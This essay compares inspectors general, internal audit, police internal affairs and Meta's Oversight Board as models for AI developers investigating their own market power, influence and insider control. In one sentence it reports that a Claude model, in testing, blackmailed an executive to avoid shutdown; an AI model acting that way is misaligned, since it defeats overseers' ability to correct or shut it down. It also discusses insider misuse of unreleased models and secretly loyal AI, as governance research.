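# What AI developers can learn from inspectors general, internal audit, police internal affairs and Meta's Oversight Board about investigating themselves

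## Four ways in which institutions investigate themselves

Self-investigation is inquiry into an organisation by people whom that organisation employs, funds or appoints. Government agencies, companies and police forces all practise it, and the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the question of how to do it well. Insiders have an advantage as investigators because they know where the records are, understand the technical work and can question colleagues without a court order. But their employer usually has an interest in what they find. In 1978, a US Senate committee described "the inherent conflict of interest" when auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit.

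Inspectors general, corporate internal audit, police internal affairs units and Meta's Oversight Board have all faced that conflict, and each has enough of a record to judge.

### The four institutions

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. Seventy now work under federal statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. Their offices audit whole programmes, inspect particular operations and investigate individual employees, contractors and grant recipients, either on their own initiative or because a law or a member of Congress demands it. Congress gave the State Department an "inspector general and comptroller" in 1959, and in 1976 it put an inspector general into the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare,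 where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit units. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 agencies. The Act is usually explained as a response to Watergate, the scandal that forced President Richard Nixon to resign in 1974. In a 2025 ruling reported in Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*, Judge Ana Reyes said that the public insisted on change and that Congress passed the Act because it was anxious to restore trust. President Jimmy Carter, who signed the Act that October, also saw it as an answer to Watergate, according to Federal News Network's *Inspectors general a good government experiment celebrate 40 years of oversight*. But Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, traced the idea to Jim Naughton, a congressional staff member who had worried about closed decision-making in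 the agencies since before Watergate. The Watergate explanation also doesn't quite fit the Act's contents, which deal mostly with waste, fraud and inefficiency in programmes, whereas Carter's complaint about Watergate was abuse of power, including the use of the tax service and the CIA against domestic enemies.

Internal audit is a company unit that checks whether management's controls work (for example, whether two people approve every large payment) and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's rulebook, covers efficiency, the reliability of reporting, compliance with the law, the protection of assets and even "ethical culture". The weakness of internal audit is that the managers under audit may also run the audit unit. Companies settled on the audit committee as the remedy. This is a group of independent directors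 that oversees the company's accounts, controls and auditors. In the United States the idea gained support after the McKesson & Robbins affair of 1938, in which a drug company was found to have reported inventory that did not exist. The New York Stock Exchange and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, then recommended that directors from outside management choose a company's outside auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required most listed companies to have a committee of independent directors. Internal auditors now typically report to that committee or to the full board.

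An internal affairs unit is the part of a police force that investigates complaints against its own officers. EBSCO's *Internal affairs*, a reference article, lists abuse, excessive force and breaches of law or department policy among the subjects it investigates. Large forces have specialised units, and small ones assign the work to individual officers. *Standards and Guidelines for Internal Affairs*, from the COPS Office (the Justice Department's office for community policing), lists four standard results of an inquiry. The one that matters most to the person who complained is "sustained", which means that the investigation found the complaint proven. Police forces created these units themselves, often under pressure from critics. *Internal Affairs*, a page on the unofficial site Baltimore City Police History, reproduces an account of one such case. Civil rights groups wanted a civilian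 review board, a body of citizens from outside the department who would investigate and judge complaints of brutality. They got a Complaint Evaluation Board as a compromise, and the department formed an internal investigation squad to work with it. Los Angeles eventually went further and created an inspector general to audit and investigate the whole department after the beating of Rodney King in 1991, according to a study from the COPS Office. A guide by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, written with a grant from the COPS Office, calls internal affairs the primary method of reassuring the community that the police will deal with misconduct. But a unit can do a good deal to reassure the community while discovering very little misconduct.

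Meta's Oversight Board is the youngest of the four and has the narrowest subject. Meta created and funds it to review the company's decisions about whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. Such decisions had regularly embarrassed the company. In 2016 Facebook, as the company was then called, removed a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and restored it only after protests, including one from Norway's prime minister. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own, and proposed an independent body to hear appeals. The company published a charter in 2019, and the first members took their seats in 2020.

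All four arose from outside pressure, but only the inspector general system was designed entirely by an outside body, Congress, which also wrote it into law. Police departments and Facebook designed their own systems.

### Independence, and what it is not

Structural independence means arrangements in statutes, contracts and organisation charts that keep the investigated party from controlling the investigator's questions, job, money, evidence or reports. Objectivity is the investigator's own freedom from bias. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair an audit unit's ability to work without bias, and objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude".

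The standards for government auditors, set by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, use these words differently. GAO's *Independence*, the part of the standards on this subject, divides independence into "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance". Independence of mind is very close to what internal auditors call objectivity. GAO still separates the underlying dangers. A bias threat arises when an auditor's convictions or loyalties may distort the work, and a structural threat arises from the audit office's place in the organization, for instance inside the reporting line of the areas it audits.

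An investigator can be independent or objective without being both. The Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the British and Irish institute of internal auditors, describes independent auditors who bring their own prejudices to the work and fair-minded auditors whose managers interfere with it. GAO's staff work for Congress, so the agencies they audit cannot fire them or rewrite their reports. But no reporting line can remove an analyst's personal conflict of interest. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* explains that an analyst with a loan from a federal small business programme should not audit that programme, because the analyst has a personal stake in the result.

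Structure gets so much weight mostly because outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind. GAO's test is whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude that the auditor is independent, and that person can judge only from circumstances, such as who hired the auditor, who pays and who can stop the report.

Expertise, the knowledge and skill to do the work, is often in tension with independence, because people tend to acquire it by working for the organisation being investigated or for its competitors. Inspectors general are meant to have both. Their staff work inside the agency, which lets them learn its programmes in depth, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and they can also report their findings outside the agency, to Congress.

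Independence also does not bring the authority to punish, meaning the power to discipline people or order changes. Auditors usually lack this power by design. GAO treats deciding which recommendations to implement as a management responsibility, and holds that auditors who take on management responsibilities impair their independence. This is sensible, because an auditor who runs part of the organisation will eventually audit their own decisions. But it leaves the power to act on a finding with the people whom the finding may embarrass.

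An investigative unit can have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose veteran detectives staff an internal affairs unit, but the police chief picks their cases, decides their next postings and reads their reports before anyone else does. Suppose too that the detectives go easy on former partners, and that only the chief can discipline an officer. The unit has expertise but none of the other three qualities.

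GAO's standards also set different tests of independence for internal and external reporting, a distinction that seems important for AI developers. Government auditors who work under an agency's management can count as structurally independent "for the purposes of reporting internally" only if the head of the audit office answers to the top of the agency, sits outside the unit under audit, has access to the governing body and is sufficiently removed from pressure to report without fear of reprisal. GAO requires considerably more before it considers an audit office independent when reporting to outsiders. The standards do not bind private companies, but the same reasoning applies to them. A developer's in-house research team might be independent enough to tell the chief executive and the board something unwelcome, but not independent enough for the public to rely on what it publishes.

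### Research on a developer's own power

Research on own power is a developer's study of its own market position, its influence on users and governments, and its insiders' control over its models. Its subject is the company, whereas the awkward findings that AI developers already publish are about their models. For example, Anthropic disclosed that in testing, its model Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

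Market position and resources include the developer's share of computing capacity, capital, skilled staff and customers. The developer could study how long a hospital group or government ministry that relies on its model would need to replace it if the developer suddenly withdrew access. It could make an estimate from its usage records and contracts, then test that estimate with a few willing customers.

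Influence on users and governments covers the models' effects on people's opinions as well as the company's lobbying and sales to the state. One question is whether people who discuss a proposed AI law with the company's model end up closer to the company's lobbying position than people who discuss it with a rival's model. An ordinary randomised experiment could test this by assigning volunteers to one model or the other and measuring their views before and after.

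The most delicate thing for an AI developer to investigate is how much control a few insiders have over its models. How many employees, acting together, could run the company's strongest unreleased model with its safeguards off, without anyone else noticing? Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that developers use their most advanced systems internally first, and that the people with access may have permissions, and freedom from safeguards, that no customer gets. They worry that power could accumulate without anyone outside detecting it and eventually disrupt democratic institutions, a danger that Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups examines in detail. They offer scenarios, but no evidence that insiders at any company have done this. They also acknowledge a "significant information gap" about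 how companies use AI internally, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

Outsiders can investigate some of the three objects more easily than others. An economist can estimate market shares from public data, and a university can run the persuasion experiment on any model that is on sale. But access records for unreleased models exist only inside the company, so this kind of power is the least visible from outside and self-investigation is hardest to replace.

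Developers do not deny the issue. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the dangers of powerful AI. After authoritarian governments, he wrote, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons, as Axios quotes them, resemble the objects above: these companies control large datacentres, train the leading models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash". He added that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. A month later he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Fortune).

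It is unusual for a chief executive to talk like this, and Amodei maintains that warnings about risk do not serve Anthropic's commercial interest. Perhaps so. But a general statement about "AI companies" costs much less than a specific finding about one of them. He and his six cofounders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which bears on their fortunes and leaves control over the models where it was. Anthropic even has an in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute, that could take up such questions. Whether anyone outside should believe the answers depends on who holds seven controls. Most of them appear in some form in GAO's standards for government auditors:

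- The choice of questions, including whether the investigator can open an inquiry unasked. GAO looks for protections that keep the audited body from interfering with the start, scope and timing of an audit.
- Appointment and dismissal. One of GAO's protections obliges an agency head to tell the legislature when the chief auditor loses the job, and why.
- The reporting line, which in GAO's model runs regularly to a legislature or another independent governing body.
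- Money. GAO's list of structural protections has no separate entry for it, although the standards elsewhere count restrictions on funds as a form of undue influence.
- The investigator's own ties to the people under investigation, such as a long association, a recent job in the same office or a relative in management.
- Evidence and publication: access to records and people, and freedom from interference with the content and timing of the report.
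- The response to a finding. GAO's protections do not reach this far, and an agency can ignore even a perfectly protected auditor.

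## Who decides what may be investigated

An investigator's mandate determines which matters they may examine and whether they can start an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. An investigator who can start inquiries freely may still find that the mandate excludes the most important subject. Limits on the mandate are hard to notice from outside because an inquiry that never began leaves very little evidence, whereas if a chief executive suppresses a report, someone can at least leak a draft.

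### Inspectors general and the exceptions

Inspectors general have the broadest mandate of the four. They may examine all the "programs and operations" of their agency. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* puts them under the agency head's "general supervision", but ordinarily doesn't let the head or the next officer in rank stop them from starting or finishing an audit or issuing a subpoena.

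Inspectors general can usually investigate only their own agency. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Afghanistan, where the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's share of reconstruction. Congress created a special inspector general to track the spending across agencies. Congress also requires some reviews by statute, such as a yearly evaluation of information security at the Department of Homeland Security, which leaves inspectors general less time for audits they would have chosen themselves.

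The main exceptions concern secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense*, the defence secretary controls any audit or investigation that requires access to five kinds of information:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations related to national security that other units of the department are conducting
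- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary may forbid the inspector general to start or finish such work if the secretary decides that a ban is necessary to preserve national security interests. The fifth category can be read very broadly, and the secretary decides what is necessary. But the inspector general must tell the relevant committees of Congress about a ban within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons. The provision also applies only after the inspector general has decided to act, so its wording doesn't let the secretary rule out a subject in advance.

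The U.S. Code makes similar exceptions for three other departments. The attorney general controls inquiries that need sensitive information about open cases, undercover operations or confidential sources. The Treasury secretary's power also covers the protection of people and property under federal guard, as does the homeland security secretary's under the Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. These three officials may forbid "carrying out or completing" an audit, whereas the defence secretary may also forbid "initiating" one. I think the difference matters little, because an official who can forbid an audit from continuing can stop it on its first day.

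The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998) records one use of the attorney general's power. In December 1997 Michael Bromwich, the inspector general, signed a 407-page report on allegations that US officials had ignored or protected drug dealers linked to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels. The Drug Enforcement Administration had meanwhile started using one of the report's main figures, Oscar Danilo Blandon, as an informant again. It argued that the report would endanger him and its investigation. Bromwich replied that much of Blandon's past cooperation was already public. The attorney general held the report back until July 1998, when Bromwich published it without changes. He accepted that she had not been trying to bury his findings, but thought the delay had encouraged speculation that she was.

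In that case the exception delayed a finished report but did not interfere with the 15-month inquiry, which is fairly reassuring. However, we can't tell from one case how often the power discourages an inspector general from proposing an audit, because Congress receives no notice of audits that were never proposed.

An agency can also assign a subject to a different investigator. The Justice Department's *Office of Professional Responsibility* describes a separate unit, dating from 1975, that investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers when they investigate, litigate or give legal advice. Prosecuting people is the department's most distinctive power, and complaints about how its lawyers use that power go mainly to this unit instead of the inspector general.

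Changes in how complaints arrive can matter too, because an inspector general's formal right to start an inquiry is worth less if fewer tips come in. House Oversight Democrats, who are in opposition, objected in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that his memo on administrative investigations made major changes to intake, timelines and standards of investigation.

### Audit plans and complaints

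Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the head of internal audit assesses the company's strategies, objectives and risks at least once a year and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. Auditors don't have to wait for a complaint, so they can examine a weak control before anyone exploits it.

Auditors treat a risk as anything that might prevent the company from meeting its objectives. Customers who can't leave and ministers who take the company's advice on regulation look like successes by that standard, so an audit plan based on risk would probably cover the company's power only where it might lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal. The board could still add the subject if it wanted to.

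Internal affairs units mostly wait for complaints from the public or other officers. Some also look for misconduct unprompted. New York's police, for example, run integrity tests, in which investigators stage a situation, such as leaving cash unattended, and watch what an officer does. Still, a system built on complaints mainly catches misconduct that somebody noticed and was willing to report, so it is poorly suited to detecting patterns. If an officer stops drivers of one race far more often than other drivers, each stop may look lawful, and no single driver can see the other stops.

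### What the Oversight Board may examine

Facebook defined the Oversight Board's mandate in a charter, announced in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). The version that the Oversight Board (2023) publishes lets the Board interpret Meta's content rules, order the company to allow or remove a post, uphold or reverse a label such as a warning screen, request information and explain its decisions. The Board has "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined".

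Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board about a post they made or reported, once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board chooses freely among these cases, and a committee of its members sets the criteria. This gives the Board some control over its agenda, because it can pick a post that raises a general problem, but it can't open an inquiry into a practice that no eligible case has raised.

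The Oversight Board's binding power is narrow. Under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context and acts on them if it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board's broader policy advice isn't binding. The Board can attach recommendations to a case, and it can write a policy advisory opinion on Meta's content rules if Meta requests one. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it doesn't have to agree.

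The bylaws exclude a good deal:

- posts in Marketplace, fundraisers, Facebook Dating and messages, as well as spam
- decisions on intellectual property reports, and decisions that Meta takes under legal obligations
- everything on WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct and Oculus

The 2025 bylaws still list ads, groups, pages and events as things the Board will be able to review in the future. Neither ranking, which is how Meta's software orders the posts people see, nor business strategy appears among the Board's powers. The charter lets Meta submit questions about the treatment of content that go beyond removal, so the company could ask about ranking, but users have no equivalent right.

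*The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, gives the Board's focus on individual posts as a reason to doubt that it can achieve its larger aims. The objection seems right about Meta's influence on public debate, which depends heavily on ranking and advertising. A body that rules on single posts will see only a marginal part of that influence.

The amendment rules make it easier for the Board to keep its mandate than to expand it. Meta can amend the bylaws article that contains the exclusions if it consults the Board and gets the consent of the trustees who manage the Board's company. If the amendment would remove an authority the Board already has, two-thirds of the Board's members must also agree. But the charter can't change without Meta's agreement, so the Board can't add ranking to its mandate on its own. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To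 Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, writing as a co-chair of the Board, says Meta has renewed its commitment to refer cases and seek opinions. That is welcome, but Meta still chooses what to refer.

### Cross-check and the changes of January 2025

Under its cross-check programme, Meta gave posts by selected users, including politicians and celebrities, extra review before it removed any. In January 2021 Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the Board and asked how it should treat political leaders' accounts, without mentioning cross-check. The Board learned of the programme only when it asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. It recommended that Facebook explain the system to the public, and the company replied that cross-check applied to a small number of decisions.

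That September the *Wall Street Journal*, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied, reported that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and shielded some of them from enforcement altogether. The Board then said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook conceded that it should not have referred to a small number of decisions, and asked the Board for an advisory opinion.

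In its December 2022 opinion, the Board concluded that cross-check seemed to serve Meta's business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. It also found that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts by users covered by cross-check, which could leave harmful posts up in the meantime. So the Board could criticise a commercial motive even though business strategy is not on its list. But it examined the whole programme only after a leak and a request from Meta.

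On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. The Board can give advisory opinions on content policy, but Meta did not request one before the announcement, and the charter did not require it to. The Board had no power to start a review before Meta acted, so it had to wait for suitable cases. In April, in decisions on individual posts, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effects on human rights.

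### The Anthropic Institute's agenda

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list, for an AI developer, of the questions its in-house researchers intend to study. In its launch statement for the Anthropic Institute, the company promised that the Institute would make full use of "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and report candidly on what it learned. The Institute, led by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, brings together teams that test the limits of models, study their use in society and track their effects on the economy.

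In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) set out the Institute's questions in four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI to do AI research. It developed the agenda with its staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit.

Several of Anthropic's questions come close to the subject of power. Anthropic notes that a few companies in a few countries develop AI, and asks what determines who gets access to it. It asks how concentrated the use of AI is across firms, and how this affects prices and wages. It also asks what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, and how much a model's written "constitution" affects its behaviour. In the section on AI research, it asks whether governments or companies should have the power to slow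 a sudden acceleration, and how an exercise could test the decisions of "lab leadership, boards, and governments".

The last question comes closest to Anthropic itself, since its leaders would presumably take part in such an exercise, but it is about their decisions in an emergency. No question on the list covers Anthropic's market position, its influence on legislation or the control that a few of its employees have over its models. The question about concentrated use is about the firms that adopt AI, and the one about shared beliefs covers all popular models together. Leaving out lobbying is a little awkward, because Anthropic used the same launch statement to announce a larger public policy team and its first office in Washington.

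The agenda does not prohibit other questions, and Anthropic calls it "living" and expects to add more. The Institute has also hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, which could easily extend to the conduct of AI companies. A researcher could already apply the question about shared beliefs to Claude. Anthropic has not explained in either document whether the Institute could open an inquiry that the company's executives opposed, as an inspector general has the legal right to do.

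Anthropic has recognised the underlying danger elsewhere. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also says there that it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it aims to strengthen them to make it easier for outsiders to trust its conduct. It says little about how these mechanisms work, so that would be a good first question for the Institute. Investigators could, for instance, play a few senior employees who wanted a version of Claude that was secretly loyal to them, and record who noticed and how far the attempt got.

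### Whether to leave the questions to outsiders

Developers can reasonably respond that outsiders are better placed to ask these questions. A competition authority can compel several companies to hand over documents and then compare them. Readers will trust a university's study of Anthropic's influence more than Anthropic's own. And if a company economist writes that her employer dominates a market, anyone suing the company could use that as evidence, so its lawyers will scrutinize her draft.

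I find this persuasive for market position, where a developer could meet most of its duty by giving outside economists good data. I find it less persuasive for influence on users. The best test is Meta's research on the 2020 US election, in which the company let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. The academics had the final say over their papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, considered the research sound. But he wrote in *Science* in 2023 that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the academics' independence, partly because outsiders don't understand a company's systems well enough to know what to ask for.

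The Board had the same difficulty with cross-check, because it could not ask about the programme until it had some reason to suspect it existed. The problem is worst for unreleased models, whose access records outsiders can't see. This answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for having an Institute, which rests on what only insiders can see.

A developer could still object that an inquiry into who can reach its strongest models would create a security risk, because the report would show thieves how to reach them. This concern is serious and resembles the one behind the defence secretary's veto, and the same remedy is available. The chief executive could keep the power to stop an inquiry on stated security grounds, but the investigator would have to notify a body outside management within 30 days, and the chief executive would then have to give that body the reasons.

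## Who can appoint and dismiss the investigator

An agency head who can't lawfully stop an inquiry may still be able to dismiss the investigator running it. Dismissal has a wider effect than a veto over one audit, because it interrupts all of the investigator's work and serves as a warning to their successor. Appointment matters too, since a president who picks a compliant inspector general will probably never need to dismiss them.

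Removal protection is any rule that makes an investigator harder to dismiss. From weakest to strongest, its main forms are:

- No protection. The employer can dismiss the investigator at any time without explaining why.
- Notice. The employer must tell some other body about the dismissal, usually in advance, and can then go ahead.
- Notice with reasons. The employer must also explain the decision, in a sentence or in detail depending on the rule.
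- Dismissal only for cause. The employer needs one of a short list of grounds, such as neglect of duty, and the investigator can contest it.
- A fixed term with dismissal only for cause. The investigator also knows how long the job will last.

Under a notice rule, the employer can dismiss an investigator for almost any motive, even if it must give reasons. The investigator's protection depends on how the recipient of the notice responds. A for-cause rule gives investigators a right they can enforce themselves, usually in court.

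A fixed term gives an investigator much less protection if they can be dismissed before it ends. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, after less than four years. A renewable term also makes the investigator dependent again on whoever decides the renewal, because towards the end they may be hoping for another term.

### The rules for inspectors general

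The president appoints about half of the inspectors general, including those at all the large departments, and the Senate must confirm them. The Inspector General Act requires the president to choose them without regard to party, based on their integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, law and investigation. The Act sets no fixed term for them.

Congress has twice tightened the rules for dismissing inspectors general. In 1978 it required the president to tell both houses the reasons for a dismissal but set no deadline, so the president could explain it afterwards. In 2008 it required written reasons at least 30 days in advance. In 2022 it required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and restricted the president's power to put an inspector general on leave during the notice period. It has never required the president to have cause for a dismissal.

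Agency heads appoint most of the other inspectors general, typically at smaller bodies such as Amtrak and the Smithsonian Institution, and can dismiss them after the same notice to Congress. This looks like the weaker arrangement, because the official under scrutiny has power over the investigator's job. Congress partly made up for this at agencies run by a board, by requiring two-thirds of the board to agree to a dismissal in writing. The Postal Service's inspector general has the best protection. The Service's governors appoint this official for seven years and can order a dismissal only for cause, with the agreement of at least seven governors.

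### From Reagan to Trump's first term

When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he dismissed all of the roughly 15 inspectors general he inherited from Jimmy Carter. After complaints in Congress, he renominated about a third of them. For the next four decades, new presidents generally left inspectors general in place by custom, though the Act did not require them to.

The 30-day rule had its first real test in 2009, when Barack Obama dismissed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. Obama told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin. Senators from both parties complained that this explained nothing, and the White House then gave them a longer account of Walpin's conduct. Walpin sued, but a federal appeals court decided in 2011 that Obama's original explanation satisfied the law.

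Trump used nearly the same words in 2020. In April he dismissed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress of a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. In May he dismissed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, who was investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's conduct. Pompeo acknowledged asking for the dismissal but denied that it was retaliation. Trump gave Congress 30 days' notice in both cases but put both men on leave immediately, so they could not finish their work. Judge Ana Reyes traced the 2022 amendment to these dismissals and the thin reasons Trump gave for them, according to Law&Crime's account of her ruling.

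### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed, reports that the leaders of the White House personnel office sent them two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". The agency heads then cut off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump had not notified Congress, and "changing priorities" was not a case-specific reason.

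The White House later called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. That was a reason, but it came too late to satisfy the statute and again addressed the whole group rather than each inspector general.

Eight of them sued on 12 February. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department and Christi Grimm of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose office had more than 1,600 staff. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, reinstate them and award back pay. Two days later they asked for an emergency order. Reyes refused in a ten-minute hearing and threatened to penalise them if they didn't withdraw the request, according to press reports that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises.

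The government argued that the Act required notice but not a 30-day wait before the dismissal, as Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* reports. It also argued that limits on the president's power to dismiss these officials violated the Constitution. The first argument, even if correct, could not have made these dismissals lawful, because Trump had sent no notice.

### Why the judge refused to reinstate them

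On 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, since he had given Congress neither notice nor a rationale. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general.

To get a court order reinstating them, the inspectors general had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. Everyone in the case accepted that a president may dismiss an inspector general, so if Trump had followed the law, they would have worked another 30 days. Reyes concluded that losing those 30 days was not irreparable harm. If she reinstated them, Trump could also send Congress a proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. During the case, she had raised the possibility that they would spend even that month on leave.

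She didn't decide whether the Act was constitutional, because the inspectors general would have failed either way. She also postponed their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on a dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

The ruling seems a sound application of the ordinary test for a court order, but it leaves the Act with very little force against a president who ignores it. If back pay is the only remedy and the inspectors general were entitled to just one more month, then the only consequence of breaking the law is that each of them receives a month's pay. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, was more hopeful. In Greenblatt (2025), *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, he argued that the court's acknowledgment of the violation mattered, and he hoped that better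 protection would follow.

Meanwhile, between March and May 2025, Trump nominated inspectors general for four of the eight plaintiffs' agencies. By late September the Senate had confirmed two of his nominees, Peter Thomson at the CIA and Cheryl Mason at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democrats objected to Mason because she had been a senior adviser to the VA secretary, whom she would now investigate. The Act's requirement to appoint inspectors general on ability and without regard to party did not prevent her appointment, and probably couldn't, because only the Senate enforces it.

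Acting inspectors general are even easier to replace. The law lets the president replace them if the new person already works in an inspector general's office, and Trump replaced three acting heads this way. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't establish the motive.

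### The constitutional case for dismissal at will

A 1914 law gave FTC commissioners seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This was the strongest protection on the scale, well above that of any inspector general whom the president appoints. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of those grounds. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners.

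Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to help carry out the laws. Voters can hold him responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The majority also doubted that officials become independent when Congress shields them from the president, because they often end up more dependent on Congress.

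This argument is strong for inspectors general, who have large staffs and can issue subpoenas and investigate private contractors. An inspector general might be incompetent or pursue a political grudge, and it seems reasonable that an elected official should be able to dismiss them. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in the inspectors general's lawsuit. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he called dismissal at will "the overwhelming default rule" and argued that the Court's narrow exceptions did not cover his former colleagues.

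But voters need information to hold a president responsible, and inspectors general supply some of it. A president who can dismiss them freely has some control over the evidence voters use to judge him. The Court's reasoning is much more convincing for an official who carries out the president's policy in an area such as mergers than for one who checks whether the administration is telling the truth about its own programmes.

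Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution has no provision on such dismissals and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She expected "chaos" in the lower courts over which officials the ruling covers.

Inspectors general illustrate that uncertainty. *Slaughter* concerned a limit on the grounds for dismissal, whereas the Inspector General Act leaves the grounds to the president and regulates only the procedure. Inspectors general also issue no regulations and decide no cases. But according to the official summary of the ruling, Congress and the courts have no power to "saddle" a president with subordinates he can't work with, and the Act's 30-day wait before a dismissal makes him keep such a subordinate for that long.

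The inspectors general's own case resumed after *Slaughter*. The two sides reported to Reyes on 13 July 2026, and a week later she set a timetable for the first steps towards a ruling without a trial. The back pay claim was still undecided then.

### What the courts might still allow

Inspectors general appointed by agency heads may turn out to be better protected from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not directly address "inferior officers", whose supervisors report to the president. In older cases, the Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers appointed by department heads. The Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those cases in doubt.

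A federal judge in New York has since relied on the older approach. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of James Comey, was dismissed in July 2025 by an email that cited only the president's constitutional powers. The attorney general appoints prosecutors of her rank, and Congress allows them to be dismissed only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), the judge ruled in October 2026 that the Constitution permits those limits and that her dismissal was unlawful. The Justice Department intends to appeal, according to *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI* (Summers and Lucas, 2026).

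If higher courts agree with Furman, Congress could perhaps give for-cause protection to inspectors general whom agency heads appoint, even if it can't do the same for those whom the president appoints. Congress could then make more of these jobs secure by letting agency heads fill them, but the people under investigation would be choosing their investigators.

For-cause protection also did little to keep Comey on her cases. The ruling came 15 months after her dismissal. By then she had joined a private law firm, and other prosecutors had long since taken over her cases. She won retroactive reinstatement and about five months of back pay.

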